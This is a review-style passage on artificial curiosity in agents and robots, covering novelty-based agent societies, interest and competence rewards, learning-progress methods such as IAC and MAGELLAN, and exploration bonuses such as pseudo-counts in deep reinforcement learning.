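Saunders and Gero ran three small experiments with the Muse. In one, they compared agents with different preferred levels of novelty and measured the complexity of their pictures by fractal dimension. A smooth line has a fractal dimension of about 1, and the value approaches 2 as lines fill the page. The fractal dimension of the agents' pictures rose by about 0.1 for each extra unit of preferred novelty.

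The trend cannot continue for long, since ten such units would cover the whole range from a smooth line to a solid block. Part of the trend may come from how the program measures novelty. Two drawings with 50 edge pixels each can differ in at most 100 places, while two with 300 each can differ in up to 600. An agent that needs large distances will therefore tend toward busy pictures, even if novelty and complexity have no deeper link.

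In another experiment, on fame, ten of the twelve agents preferred the same level of novelty, one preferred much less and one much more. The ten earned an average of 5.57 credits, and the other two earned none, presumably because their pictures were too dull or too strange for the rest.

The remaining experiment divided the agents into two groups with different preferences. Credits circulated within each group, but only one passed between the groups. Saunders and Gero compared the groups to cliques in the art world.

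These results show that a few simple rules can produce outsiders and cliques, even though nobody programmed the agents to ignore outsiders. The program has no standard of picture quality, so the two agents' failure can't be put down to worse pictures. An artist could therefore go unrecognised just because the audience wants a different amount of novelty.

But the simulation's rules nearly guarantee the outcomes. An agent gives credit only for novelty near its own preferred level, so if the designers create two groups with widely separated preferences, the groups will rarely reward each other. The simulation can't show that real cliques form this way. Human artists also have patrons, friends and rivals, and they have reasons other than novelty to make a picture. A better test would be to give agents a spread of preferences and see whether groups still form.

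### Larger societies

Motz ran roughly that test in 2025, in a thesis that names Saunders on its title page. Motz rebuilt the Muse for societies of 20, 50, 100, 250 and 500 agents to find out whether cliques would appear in a large population without help from the designer.

Motz replaced several parts. Training a self-organising map for each of several hundred agents would have taken too long, so a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-18, converts each picture into a list of features. A picture's novelty score is its average distance from the most similar pictures in the agent's collection, divided by how much those distances vary. The raw scores bunched between about 0.1 and 0.2, which would have used only a small part of the interest curve, so the program uses the last 10,000 scores to stretch them across the range from 0 to 1. A picture's interest therefore depends on what the whole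 society has produced lately as well as on the agent's own memory.

Motz drew each agent's preferred novelty from a bell curve centred on 0.5 and gave the punishment 1.2 times the weight of the reward. An agent that prefers a novelty of 0.5 has an interest of about 0.02 at zero novelty, 0.80 at 0.5 and −0.17 at 1. Agents whose interest fell into roughly the lowest tenth became bored and could start again from a random work in the domain.

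Motz measured cliques by *modularity*, which is high when agents interact mostly within groups and rarely between them. Motz decided in advance that modularity had to stay above 0.3 for at least 1,000 steps. It peaked at 0.35 to 0.37 within the first hundred steps, then fell below 0.1 after about 2,000. Even a society of 100 agents whose network diagram showed four neat clusters failed the test. Large societies, unlike small ones, had several hubs or many tiny clusters, but no configuration produced stable cliques.

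This supports, though not conclusively, the suspicion that the two cliques of 2001 resulted in large part from their designers' choices. Motz's rules made cliques hard to sustain. Except in runs where they broadcast to everyone, agents sent their work to recipients chosen at random each time, so they could not learn to favour a receptive audience. And if the network keeps a record of every past exchange, as its growing connectedness suggests, modularity would tend to fall over time even if agents still had favourites. Motz could test the largest society, of 500 agents, at only the two lowest levels of sharing, because each step took 15 to 30 seconds on a fast graphics processor.

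Linkola and colleagues also used a society of agents, but without the curve that favors moderate novelty. Their agents draw spirographs and prefer the most novel one, where novelty is the distance to the closest picture in memory. In each round, every agent tries several nearby gear settings and picks the most novel result. An agent can withhold its own picture or veto another agent's if it finds the picture too familiar. The agents then vote for one of the remaining pictures to join the domain.

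For a fair comparison, all societies had the same total memory (512 pictures) and the same number of trial settings per round (256), regardless of size. Larger societies' collections of 200 pictures were more novel. The number of rounds needed to build a collection fell as societies grew to about four agents, then rose because fewer pictures survived when there were more critics. Linkola and colleagues judged 4 to 16 agents a good compromise. Vetoes made the collection more novel, and self-criticism saved the group the effort of rejecting poor candidates.

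So a society can do without a penalty for excessive novelty, at least when its medium is this narrow. The agents' gears could draw only spirographs, never random noise, whereas the Muse's formulas can produce far messier images. The experiment also measured success by the same kind of distance that the agents were trying to maximise, so it shows that the society was good at finding differences, but not whether anyone would enjoy the pictures.

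### Game characters that find a trade

Saunders and Gero cited the habituating filter of Marsland and colleagues as a better measure of novelty than their own distance measure. Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher took up the idea, combining the filter with the interest curve and using the result as the reward for a learning program.

*Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Merrick and Maher, 2009) uses curious agents as minor characters in online games. It describes how a typical merchant or innkeeper stands in one place, chopping wood or drinking ale, until a player starts a conversation. Designers write such behaviour in advance, so they cannot plan for all the buildings and objects that players later add to the game world. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not solve this problem, because someone has to specify a reward for each skill. Rewarding characters for interesting events removes the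 need to list those skills.

The character in Merrick's 2008 study treats each change in its world as an event. When it uses a pick in a mine, for example, the event is "one more piece of iron ore in the inventory". A self-organising map groups similar events, and the habituation equation gives each group a novelty score that falls as its events repeat. The interest formula turns this score into a reward, and the character learns which actions bring the most reward. Merrick kept the Manchester team's constants, apart from rounding.

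In this design, repetition makes an event moderately novel. Suppose one kind of event keeps occurring without a break, and each occurrence counts as one unit of time. With Merrick's settings, its interest is 0.01 when it is completely new, 0.55 after one occurrence, 0.98 after two, 0.46 after five and 0.04 after ten. A freak event that never recurs is of almost no interest, while one that the character can repeat becomes attractive for a while and then dull.

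The same curve therefore has a different effect here than in the Muse, where a moderately novel picture is one that differs somewhat from the nearest prototype. Merrick describes interesting events as similar to earlier ones yet different. The map partly achieves this because neighbouring groups habituate together, but the number of repetitions affects interest more directly.

Merrick tested the characters in a simulated village with a mine, a smithy, a forest and a carpenter's shop. There were 53 possible tasks, such as cutting timber or smelting ore. Each type of character ran 20 times for 50,000 steps. Merrick counted a task as learned once the number of actions needed to repeat it became steady. Characters driven by interest learned about 20 tasks on average, while a comparison character with no measure of novelty learned about five. The comparison character took whatever had just happened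 as its goal and kept that goal for about a thousand steps on average.

Two characters with identical programs developed different habits because they had different experiences. One spent most of its time mining ore, smelting it and forging weapons, while the other cut timber and made furniture. Merrick calls them a blacksmith and a carpenter. A designer can therefore create characters with different trades without writing separate rules for each.

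In a second test, monsters appeared halfway through and broke the forge and the lathe. Characters driven by interest, or by interest and competence together, had stopped learning by then, but they went on to learn between 7 and 12 new behaviours, including killing monsters and running away from them. Merrick's *competence* motive is strongest for tasks in which the character's learning errors are moderate, which are tasks the character has partly mastered. Characters that followed whichever of the two motives was stronger adapted significantly better than those driven by interest alone.

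The village experiments show that a general reward can lead to varied and structured behaviour, but not that the Wundt curve was responsible, because the comparison included no character that sought novelty without the curve.

### Lego robots with four kinds of reward

Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, compared rewards based on novelty, interest, competence and random numbers on a real robot. The robot, called the "Crab", was built from a Lego Mindstorms kit, with one motor for its left legs, one for its right legs and an accelerometer to detect movement and tilt. The rest of the program stayed the same, and each version ran five times for 4,000 steps, or about half an hour.

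The motives of novelty, interest and competence all produced significantly more stable behaviour than random rewards. Merrick measured stability as the share of time the robot spent repeating sequences of postures. The three motives did not differ significantly in stability or in how many different sequences they produced. Competence led the robot to practise each sequence once for a long period, while novelty and interest led it to return to the same sequence a few times.

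Engineers often prefer interest to plain novelty for robots because sensor noise always looks new. Merrick found no sign that interest had this advantage, even though the Crab's sensors were noisy, and concluded that novelty worked at least as well. Five runs would not reveal a small difference, but the suggested explanation is sensible. A random reading seldom recurs in the same circumstances, so the learning program has little chance to connect it with an action. A robot that can produce noise through its own actions, for example by switching on a television, could still learn to seek noise, because the same action would be rewarded every time.

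The bottom of the interest curve mattered more than the top. When Merrick used a curve with no aversion to familiar things, the robot never moved. Its interest in its starting posture fell to a very small positive number, but the program had set the value of everything untried to zero, so standing still always had the highest value. The problem disappeared when familiar postures earned a negative reward. In the 2008 formula, a completely habituated event still earns about 0.02, so a program that combined that formula with starting values of zero and no random exploration could get stuck in the same way.

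None of the rewards taught the Crab to walk. It mostly raised and lowered its legs. Some sequences were up to 106 postures long but had no clear function. The "Ant", an earlier and simpler robot with one motor driving all its legs, had learned a ten-posture walk. It used a variant of the competence reward that penalised keeping still and led it to explore rapidly at first. On the Crab, the same variant produced so much exploration that behaviour was slow to settle.

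### Robots that sing and robots that break walls

The simulations leave out people, who would bring their own tastes to the exchange. Saunders and colleagues addressed this with Curious Whispers, a small group of mobile robots that compose and exchange songs. In the second version, which Saunders and Gemeinboeck describe in *Accomplice*, each robot has a speaker, a microphone and a movable plastic hood. It makes up simple tunes, judges their novelty and value, and plays the other robots the ones it finds interesting. When a robot hears a tune it values, it tries to compose a variation.

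The hood lets a robot rehearse. With the hood closed, the robot plays a tune to itself and analyses the sound with the same hardware and software it uses for other robots' songs, so it does not need to simulate how the tune would sound.

The robots exchange tunes even when nobody is there, but people can join in with a three-button synthesiser. If a visitor plays a phrase that a robot finds interesting, the robot adopts it, so a fragment of a well-known song can spread through the group. This brings the visitor's musical knowledge into the robots' culture, although the robots have no access to what the song means to the visitor.

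Saunders and Gemeinboeck's own installation, *Accomplice*, hides robots behind a gallery wall. Each robot moves on rails and carries a camera and a motorised punch. It earns reward for capturing interesting images, which it can create by punching holes in the plasterboard. Unlike the Muse's agents, these robots measure both novelty and surprise. An image might be novel because it contains a new colour, or surprising because the robot did not expect it near a familiar landmark or after a particular action.

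The holes eventually become large enough for the cameras to detect visitors, who then count as changes in the robots' surroundings. The artists, Saunders and Gemeinboeck, report from their own observation that people were keen for the robots to notice them, but that the robots soon lost interest and returned to the wall. They planned to record the movements of robots and visitors together in later exhibitions, which would show how much the two affect each other.

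### Surprise as the judge

Macedo used surprise to decide what is creative, applying the model behind S-EUNE to a society of author-agents and jury-agents. An author-agent makes an object and presents it to the jury-agents, which compute how surprising it is and turn their attention to it if the score is high. The author-agent then simulates happiness or pride if its object gets the jury's attention, and sadness if it doesn't.

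The exchange resembles the Muse's system of credits, but a jury-agent has no upper limit on how much surprise it likes, so the most surprising object gets the most attention. An author can also fail because its jury has already come across many similar objects, even if the work is new to the author.

Grace and Maher, in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*, start from a different problem. Unlike human designers, a program that generates objects and keeps the ones with high scores never chooses anything in particular to explore. In one study, architects often redefined their task after making unexpected discoveries in their own sketches, and the new task led to further discoveries. Grace and Maher propose a way for a machine to do something similar.

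Their program would estimate how likely an object is to appear in the domain and how confident the program is in that estimate. If it meets an object that it had considered unlikely, but its confidence was low, the object is *inexplicable*. The program didn't know enough to make a good prediction, so it learns from the object without being surprised. If its confidence was high, the object is *unexpected*, and the program is surprised.

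They illustrate this with an imaginary program that invents recipes. Early in its training, it encounters a dish that takes eight hours to cook. It has processed too few recipes to predict cooking times confidently, so the dish is merely inexplicable. Later, after processing many Western recipes, it confidently predicts that ginger will appear in cakes and biscuits with butter and sugar. A recipe for chicken with ginger and soy sauce is then unexpected.

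Like the confidence-corrected measures of surprise, this method treats a beginner and an expert differently even when both give an event the same probability.

Surprise then changes what the program makes. Suppose it finds chicken paprikash, which in this example combines a flour-thickened sauce with spices more typical of a curry. The program identifies the rules that made this combination seem unlikely and, for a time, looks for other recipes that break them rather than for novelty in general. These might include a flour-thickened sauce with chocolate or a curry baked in a pie. Grace and Maher call this *specific curiosity*, after Berlyne. They reason that an area that has produced one surprise probably contains others.

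In Berlyne's specific exploration, an animal looks for a missing piece of information, so it can stop when it finds it. In Grace and Maher's version, a program looks for more objects of the surprising kind, and they do not say when it should stop. Spiced sauces should stop being surprising as the program learns about them, but a search using the old rules would keep scoring them highly. A working system would need to update those rules or set a time limit. The recipe program was only a thought experiment, so it is no evidence that searching near a surprise works better than searching elsewhere.

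### New but useless

A random string of letters is almost certainly new, but few people would call it creative. The usual definition of creativity, which Grace and Maher trace to Newell, Shaw and Simon in 1959, requires value as well as novelty. They call something with novelty alone "merely weird". The summary of one account of curious design agents by Saunders, listed in *Intrinsically Motivated Computational Creativity*, starts from the same premise that people generally recognise creative products as both useful and novel. If creativity requires both, the Muse models at most half of it.

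One reply is that the definition is a test for finished work and doesn't help produce it. *Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents* makes this argument and presents curiosity as a process that a machine can follow. Its examples include a virtual meeting room that observes what people do and uses curiosity to decide which of their actions to learn from. The reply is partly right, since a painter at an empty canvas cannot yet check whether the painting is valuable. But a process that often produces useless things still needs some way to discard them.

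The Muse's society offers one way, since a picture must interest other agents before it earns credit. This prevents an agent from declaring itself creative, but it does little to test a picture's value, because the other agents also judge only novelty. Novelty may be enough for some kinds of art, where holding an audience's attention is much of the purpose, but not for a functional design such as a bridge.

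Grace and Maher prefer to measure value separately. Their recipe program would use ratings from people who had tried the dishes, and only recipes that were both valuable and surprising would count as creative. This answers the objection directly, but the program depends on human judgments and may get few of them for unusual recipes, where they are most needed.

Merrick's experiments suggest that useful behavior can also come from an agent's surroundings. The blacksmith made weapons and the carpenter made furniture because the village's designer had filled it with useful tools, so almost any long sequence of actions that changed the village was likely to resemble work. The Crab had a similar kind of reward but no such tools, and its longest routines achieved nothing.

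Schmidhuber's answer is to measure an observation's novelty by how much it helps the agent understand the world. Random letters would then score badly because they contain nothing to learn.

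## Curiosity about what can be learned: learning progress and the problem of noise

Schmidhuber came to reward understanding after he found a flaw in one of his own earlier designs, which rewarded a program for its prediction errors. The flaw concerns *unlearnable noise*, which is input that stays unpredictable however long an agent studies it. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent's reward is the size of its prediction error, and it acts to collect as much reward as it can.
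2. Where events follow rules that the agent can learn, its errors shrink with practice and the reward runs out.
3. Where events are random, practice helps only up to a point. If a screen shows random numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, the best forecast is always 0.5. The squared error then averages 1/12, or about 0.083, however long the agent watches.
4. Eventually the noise pays better than anything else within reach, and an agent that has found it has no reason to leave.

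Television static is the usual example, and the one that Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) use in *The Playground Experiment*.

The noise doesn't have to be truly random. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, also include situations that are too complex for the robot's learning program and situations whose causes its sensors cannot detect. Their example is a robot that keeps driving fast into a wall. The laws of mechanics determine how it bounces, but the robot cannot measure its own body and the wall precisely enough to predict the result. A robot rewarded for unpredictable results could damage itself this way.

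The trap requires noise that is worse in some places than in others. Oudeyer and colleagues accept that seeking errors works well when everything is learnable and any noise is uniform, because errors are then larger where the agent has more to learn. Few real environments are like that. Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer (2017), in *Motivated Cognition*, argue that many of the tasks available in a natural environment are impossible to master, so an agent with limited time has to choose selectively.

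### From errors to improvements

The two main parts of the flawed design were a world model that predicted what the program would sense next and a controller that chose actions and received a reward whenever the model was wrong. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) explains that he expected this to produce something like boredom. As the model improved, the reward would shrink, and the controller would move on to parts of the world that were still unpredictable. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) writes that the design relied on the optimistic assumption that the model would improve wherever its error was high.

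The revised controller of 1991 is rewarded for improvements in its world model. An added confidence module learns how large the world model's error tends to be in each situation. After every action, the program corrects the world model and updates the confidence module. The reward is the module's error estimate before the update minus its estimate afterwards. If the estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.28, the reward is 0.02, and if it rises, the reward is negative. In front of television static, the estimate settles at a high level, and its small rises and falls roughly cancel out.

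Schmidhuber also wanted the program to learn easy things before hard ones. Rewarding it for errors tends to reverse this order, because hard things produce larger errors.

He tested the revised controller in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed fixed rules. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. But the comparison didn't include the older controller, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvements in prediction instead of prediction errors.

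Measuring improvement from a single experience also causes problems. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that chance can easily distort the measurement, and that the method fails with programs that learn from one example. A program that memorises each event would show a large improvement on that event even if the event was random.

Schmidhuber later proposed testing the old and new models on everything the agent has experienced so far. One version measures a model by the length, in bits, of a program that can reproduce this history. Memorising random events does not make the program shorter, so the agent gets no reward for it. However, the shortest such program cannot be computed in general, and even the simpler tests take longer as the history grows.

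### A reward for better estimates

An agent can still learn something from random events, such as how a coin is weighted. In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (1995), Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built an agent that seeks this kind of knowledge.

The agent counts what happens each time it takes a given action in a given state. If it has tried the action n times and reached a particular state c times, it estimates the probability of reaching that state as c/n. Its reward is the total change in these estimates after one more try:

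D = Σ |new estimate − old estimate|

Suppose an action leads at random to one of ten states, and the agent has reached each of them equally often. Its next try earns a reward of about 0.16 after 10 tries, 0.018 after 100 and 0.0018 after 1,000. The outcome remains just as unpredictable, but the agent learns less about the probabilities from each try. An action that always has the same result earns nothing after the first try. Storck and colleagues also tried rewards based on changes in entropy and on a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which likewise shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tries.

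In their larger test world, 99 of the 100 states were completely predictable and the last led to any state at random. The agent soon learned to head for the random state because it could improve its estimates most there. It took 26 million steps to build a model with 459 of the 460.5 units of entropy in the true one, while random exploration took 1.6 billion.

The advantage took time to appear. In a smaller world with ten states, the agent's model was much worse than the one built by random exploration after 1,024 steps, and became better only between 8,192 and 16,384 steps. Better knowledge also doesn't always lead to better performance. Storck and colleagues mention other experiments in which curiosity helped an agent reach an external goal in one environment and slowed it down in another.

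The method also relies on the agent recognising when it is in the same state again, so a robot with noisy sensors needs a way to group similar situations.

### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, designed Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC) to do this. The robot seeks *learning progress*, the rate at which its predictions are getting better in some region of experience. The algorithm works as follows:

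1. **Store.** The robot records its sensor readings, the settings of its action and what it sensed next.
2. **Split.** All experience starts in one region. When a region holds too many records (more than 50 in the 2004 version), the program divides it in two at a value of one sensor or action setting. It chooses the cut that makes the results within each half as similar as possible.
3. **Predict.** Each region has its own predictor. In these experiments, it found the most similar stored case and forecast the same result.
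4. **Track errors.** After each action, the program adds the squared prediction error to that region's list.
5. **Measure progress.** For each region, the program subtracts the average recent error from the average error somewhat earlier.
6. **Act.** The program considers a sample of possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and picks the action whose region shows the most progress. A fixed share of the time, it acts at random instead.

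Suppose a robot's experience has three regions: a blank wall it has mastered watching, a ball it is still learning to push, and television static.

| Region | Earlier average error | Recent average error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall (mastered) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ball (learnable) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Static (random) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |

Suppose a robot can either watch television static or push a ball. If it seeks high prediction error, it will keep watching the static, which it can never learn to predict. A robot that uses Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC) will push the ball instead, because it seeks activities where its prediction error is falling. Once its error for the ball levels off, it will move on to whatever it is then getting better at predicting.

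The regions prevent a subtler mistake. Some earlier programs compared the current error with the error a moment before, whatever the robot had been doing. By that measure, turning from the static to the wall counts as progress of 0.82, although the robot has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that such a robot could get stuck opening and closing its eyes in front of the television. If the robot also counts the 0.82 it loses each time it looks back, alternating brings no overall gain, but swings of that size would still hide the 0.12 that comes from real learning.

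Oudeyer and colleagues tested IAC on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker. The robot had to predict its distance from a toy, without being told that the toy reacted to the pitch of the robot's sounds. One range of pitches made the toy move at random. Another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. A third made the toy stay still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove.

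After about 250 random actions, the robot mostly made the sounds that brought the toy to it. Once it could predict the result, it switched to the sounds that kept the toy still and practised driving. It rarely made the sounds that caused the toy to move randomly. Over 100 simulations, it learned the driving task about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, and its final predictions were slightly better.

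Oudeyer and colleagues report that a robot using IAC also beat one that always chose the action with the largest expected error. This comparison directly tests the argument about noise, but they illustrate it with a typical run and give averages only for IAC and random action.

### The Playground Experiment

The best-known test of IAC used a real robot, Sony's dog-shaped AIBO, on a baby's play mat with a toy to bite and a toy to bash. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg, or crouch and bite, but not walk. Five numbers controlled these movements: two for the direction of the head, two for the strength and angle of the swing, and one for the depth of the crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

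The robot tried to predict these three values from its own movements. It had no information about which movements affected which sensors. Each action took about a second, and the toys came to rest before the next one.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in 2004, the behaviour changed in five phases:

- The robot moved at random.
- It stopped biting and bashing and mostly looked around, often at nothing.
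- It bit and bashed a great deal, but seldom towards a toy.
- It turned towards the toys, but tried to bite or bash either one.
- It bit the toy it could bite and bashed the toy it could bash. At times it matched the right action to the right toy 30 times as often as a robot acting at random.

Other runs on the real robot followed a similar pattern, with some differences in detail. Each run took many hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a computer model of the play mat on them, and ran IAC 200 times in the model. In all 200 runs, the robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and in 78% it also went through a period of repeatedly bashing the right toy. In 34%, it followed the full sequence of looking around first, then practising both biting and bashing without aim, and then matching each action to the right toy.

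Nobody had programmed these skills as goals, so the experiment shows that a general reward can lead a robot from simple to more complex behaviour. It is weaker evidence that learning progress is the best reward for this, because the only comparison was with random action. A robot that sought novelty or prediction error might have gone through similar stages. The order in which the skills appeared may depend largely on the robot's body, as looking takes two settings, biting three and bashing four. Oudeyer and colleagues note that simpler actions tended to come first.

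The play mat also had little noise, apart from people walking past and setting off the sensor for swinging objects. The simulated toy is therefore the better test of whether IAC avoids noise.

### Measuring progress or fixing a preference

Learning progress and the Wundt curve both steer an agent away from what is too familiar and what is too strange. The designer usually decides in advance how much novelty is best when using the curve, as in the interest formula Merrick used. An agent guided by learning progress finds this out by trying, and the best amount changes as it learns.

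Seeking moderate novelty and seeking learning progress should often lead an agent to the same choices, because moderately new things are often the ones it can learn from. Gottlieb and colleagues also find that people are most curious about trivia questions when they are moderately confident of the answer. This fits both accounts, since people might prefer a middle level of uncertainty for its own sake, or they might expect to learn the most from it.

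But the two rules can disagree in several situations:

- **Mild noise.** A lamp flickers slightly and at random. If each flicker differs moderately from those in memory, an agent that measures novelty by similarity may stay interested for a long time. Its predictions don't improve, so a measure of progress soon rejects the lamp.
- **Strange but simple things.** A robot meets a machine unlike anything in its memory, but pressing the machine's one button always turns on a light. The curve may keep the robot away, while a few presses would reveal rapid progress.
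- **Familiar things with a hidden pattern.** A robot passes the same lift every day without being able to predict when its doors will open. The lift is no longer novel, but the robot could still make progress by learning the timetable.

The curve is faster to use because it can rate something after one look, whereas measuring learning progress requires repeated attempts. If trying something could destroy the robot, its designer would probably want it to be somewhat cautious with very unfamiliar things, whatever it might learn from them.

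### Fourteen rewards compared

Researchers have proposed many rewards of this kind but rarely compare them, as Ady (2023) points out in *Specific Machine Curiosity*. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared fourteen in a deliberately simple setting. The agent faced several changing signals and could observe only one at a time. A separate small program predicted each signal, and the agent had to keep their average error low. Some signals were easy to predict, some drifted over time, and some were too noisy to learn from. The agent received no outside reward.

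Simple rewards for the amount of learning were the most reliable and the easiest to tune, provided that the prediction programs were "introspective". An introspective program makes larger corrections when it can make progress and smaller ones when it cannot. These rewards included Bayesian surprise and the amount by which the program's stored values had changed.

The condition matters because of how the programs learn. Each one corrects its forecast by a fraction of its latest error:

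new forecast = old forecast + α × error

Suppose an agent's forecast of a random signal is typically off by 10. With the learning rate α fixed at 0.1, each observation moves the forecast by about 1, and an agent rewarded for change will keep watching. An introspective program reduces α as it fails to improve. At an α of 0.001, the forecast moves by only 0.01, and the program earns almost no reward from the noise.

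A designer can deal with noise through the learning program as well as through the reward. The counting agent of Storck and colleagues already did something similar, because each new observation changed its estimates less than the one before. But its corrections shrank even if the world changed, while an introspective program can make its own corrections larger again.

Linke and colleagues studied the rewards in a world with a single state to avoid other complications. The agent never had to travel to reach a signal, and the prediction programs shared nothing. Their result is a good reason to examine the learner before blaming the reward, but it doesn't establish which reward would work best on a robot.

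### Where measured progress goes wrong

An agent can only estimate its learning progress, and the estimates are noisy. IAC typically compares two averages of about 25 errors, taken 15 observations apart. If individual errors in predicting the television static have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.065, even though the robot is learning nothing. This noise rarely matters while progress on the ball is 0.12. When progress on the ball has dropped to 0.02, the static will show more estimated progress by chance nearly 40% of the time.

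Longer averages would reduce these mistakes but make the robot slower to react. It was already slow in the test with the simulated toy. In a typical run, the robot that acted at random was ahead on the driving task for roughly the first 3,000 actions, because the IAC robot was still practising the easier task.

An agent also can't detect progress until it has made some. A skill that requires 200 failures before the first success looks unlearnable for the first 200 attempts. IAC's random actions occasionally give the agent a chance to discover such a skill, but an agent guided mainly by recent progress tends to prefer activities in which it improves steadily from the start.

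The results also depend on how the program divides up experience. In the simulated test, the first split separated the sounds that made the toy jump from nearly everything else. This left the random movement and the learnable driving task in the same region, and its error rose. The robot could not detect progress on driving until the program split that region again. Smaller regions would separate activities better, but each would hold fewer observations and give noisier estimates.

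Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Their robot chose each action only by the progress expected from it, so it could not cross a dull area to reach an interesting one. It was also unclear how to compare progress between activities that need different kinds of description.

### Language-model agents that choose their own goals

Dividing up experience is even harder when a goal can be almost any sentence. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) tackled this problem in *MAGELLAN*, using an agent built on a large language model. The agent chooses goals written in ordinary language and practises them in a simulated world. Its learning progress is the change in its chance of success at a goal, not in its prediction errors.

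Earlier ways to measure learning progress each have a drawback. An agent can regularly retest itself on every goal, but this takes too long when there are many. It can use only the results from goals it has practised, but then it misses improvements that carry over from one goal to another. Experts can sort the goals into groups, but this may hide differences between goals in the same group and ignore learning that carries over between groups.

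MAGELLAN uses the language model itself to estimate the chance of success from the wording of a goal. The system trains this estimator on the agent's recent successes and failures and keeps older copies of it. Learning progress for a goal g is then

|current estimate for g − older estimate for g|

If the estimate for a goal has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, its progress is 0.3. Progress is zero for a goal that stays at 0.95 and for an impossible goal that stays at 0. The agent usually picks goals in proportion to their progress and otherwise picks at random. Because the estimator treats similar sentences similarly, practice on one goal also updates the estimates for related goals.

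The formula uses the absolute value of the change, so a goal that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. But this means chance fluctuations always count as progress, whereas in IAC they tend to cancel out over time.

Gaven and colleagues tested the system in Little-Zoo, a text-only world whose goals vary in difficulty and belong to hidden families based on common sense. The agent mastered every goal with MAGELLAN, while earlier methods failed unless they had extensive help from experts. MAGELLAN did about as well as the version with expert-defined groups. It could also estimate progress on goals the agent had never tried, which helped the agent adapt faster when the researchers added new ones.

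This is a convincing answer to the problem of grouping goals, at least when similarly worded goals require similar skills. The researchers built Little-Zoo to test that kind of generalisation, so the advantage could be smaller when similarly worded goals require different skills.

Language models can also pick goals without a measure of learning progress. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that their choices do not match people's. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) examines whether language-model agents take up activities of their own when nobody has built in a reward for novelty or learning progress. In the experiment by Poli and colleagues, people followed their own learning progress unprompted. If language models don't, their designers may have to measure it for them.

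## Novelty and surprise as rewards in deep reinforcement learning and present-day robots

Deep reinforcement learning trains large neural networks to choose actions directly from images. Learning progress is hard to measure in such networks, and Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do it. Researchers therefore turned to simpler measures of novelty and surprise, which an agent can compute after a single observation.

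Researchers needed measures of novelty and surprise because rewards are often sparse. By 2015, deep reinforcement learning had produced agents that played many Atari video games well. Most of those games award points so often that an agent pressing buttons at random soon scores and can start learning. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the player has to cross rooms full of traps, and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random player finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves the room once every few million.

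The usual remedy is to add an intrinsic reward to the game's own. In the notation of *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), the agent learns from

r = e + βi

where e is the reward from the game, i is the intrinsic reward and β sets its weight. The methods differ in how they compute i.

### Pseudo-counts

A bonus of 1/n for the nth visit works in a row of ten rooms, but hardly any two screens of a video game are identical, so nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*, an estimate of how often the agent has seen screens like the current one.

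Their agent trains a density model, a program that gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of the current screen, and ρ′ the probability the model would give it after training on it once more. For a model that simply counted, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of times the screen has appeared and n is the total number of screens. Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

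N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The pseudo-count depends on how much one more observation of a screen would raise the probability the model assigns to it. If that probability is 0.001 and another observation would double it to 0.002, the pseudo-count is about 1. If another observation would raise it only to 0.0011, the pseudo-count is about 10.

The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the screen's pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 100. The bonus is larger for rare screens and smaller for those similar to screens already seen, because training the density model on one screen raises the probability of others like it. Bellemare and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that the model's information gain from a screen is never more than 1/N. The model therefore learns little about which screens are common from a screen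 with a high pseudo-count, though the agent may still not know where its actions lead.

They tested the bonus on five hard games, with five trials each. In Montezuma's Revenge, most earlier agents had averaged close to zero points. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. Across 60 Atari games, a standard learning program failed to clearly beat random play in 15 games without the bonus and 10 with it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) kept the method but replaced the simple density model with a neural network.

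### Prediction error in learned features

Pathak and colleagues used surprise instead. They gave the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If the agent tries to predict every pixel, it will keep making errors about the leaves, even though the leaves don't affect it. The researchers wanted the agent to predict only things that it can affect or that can affect it.

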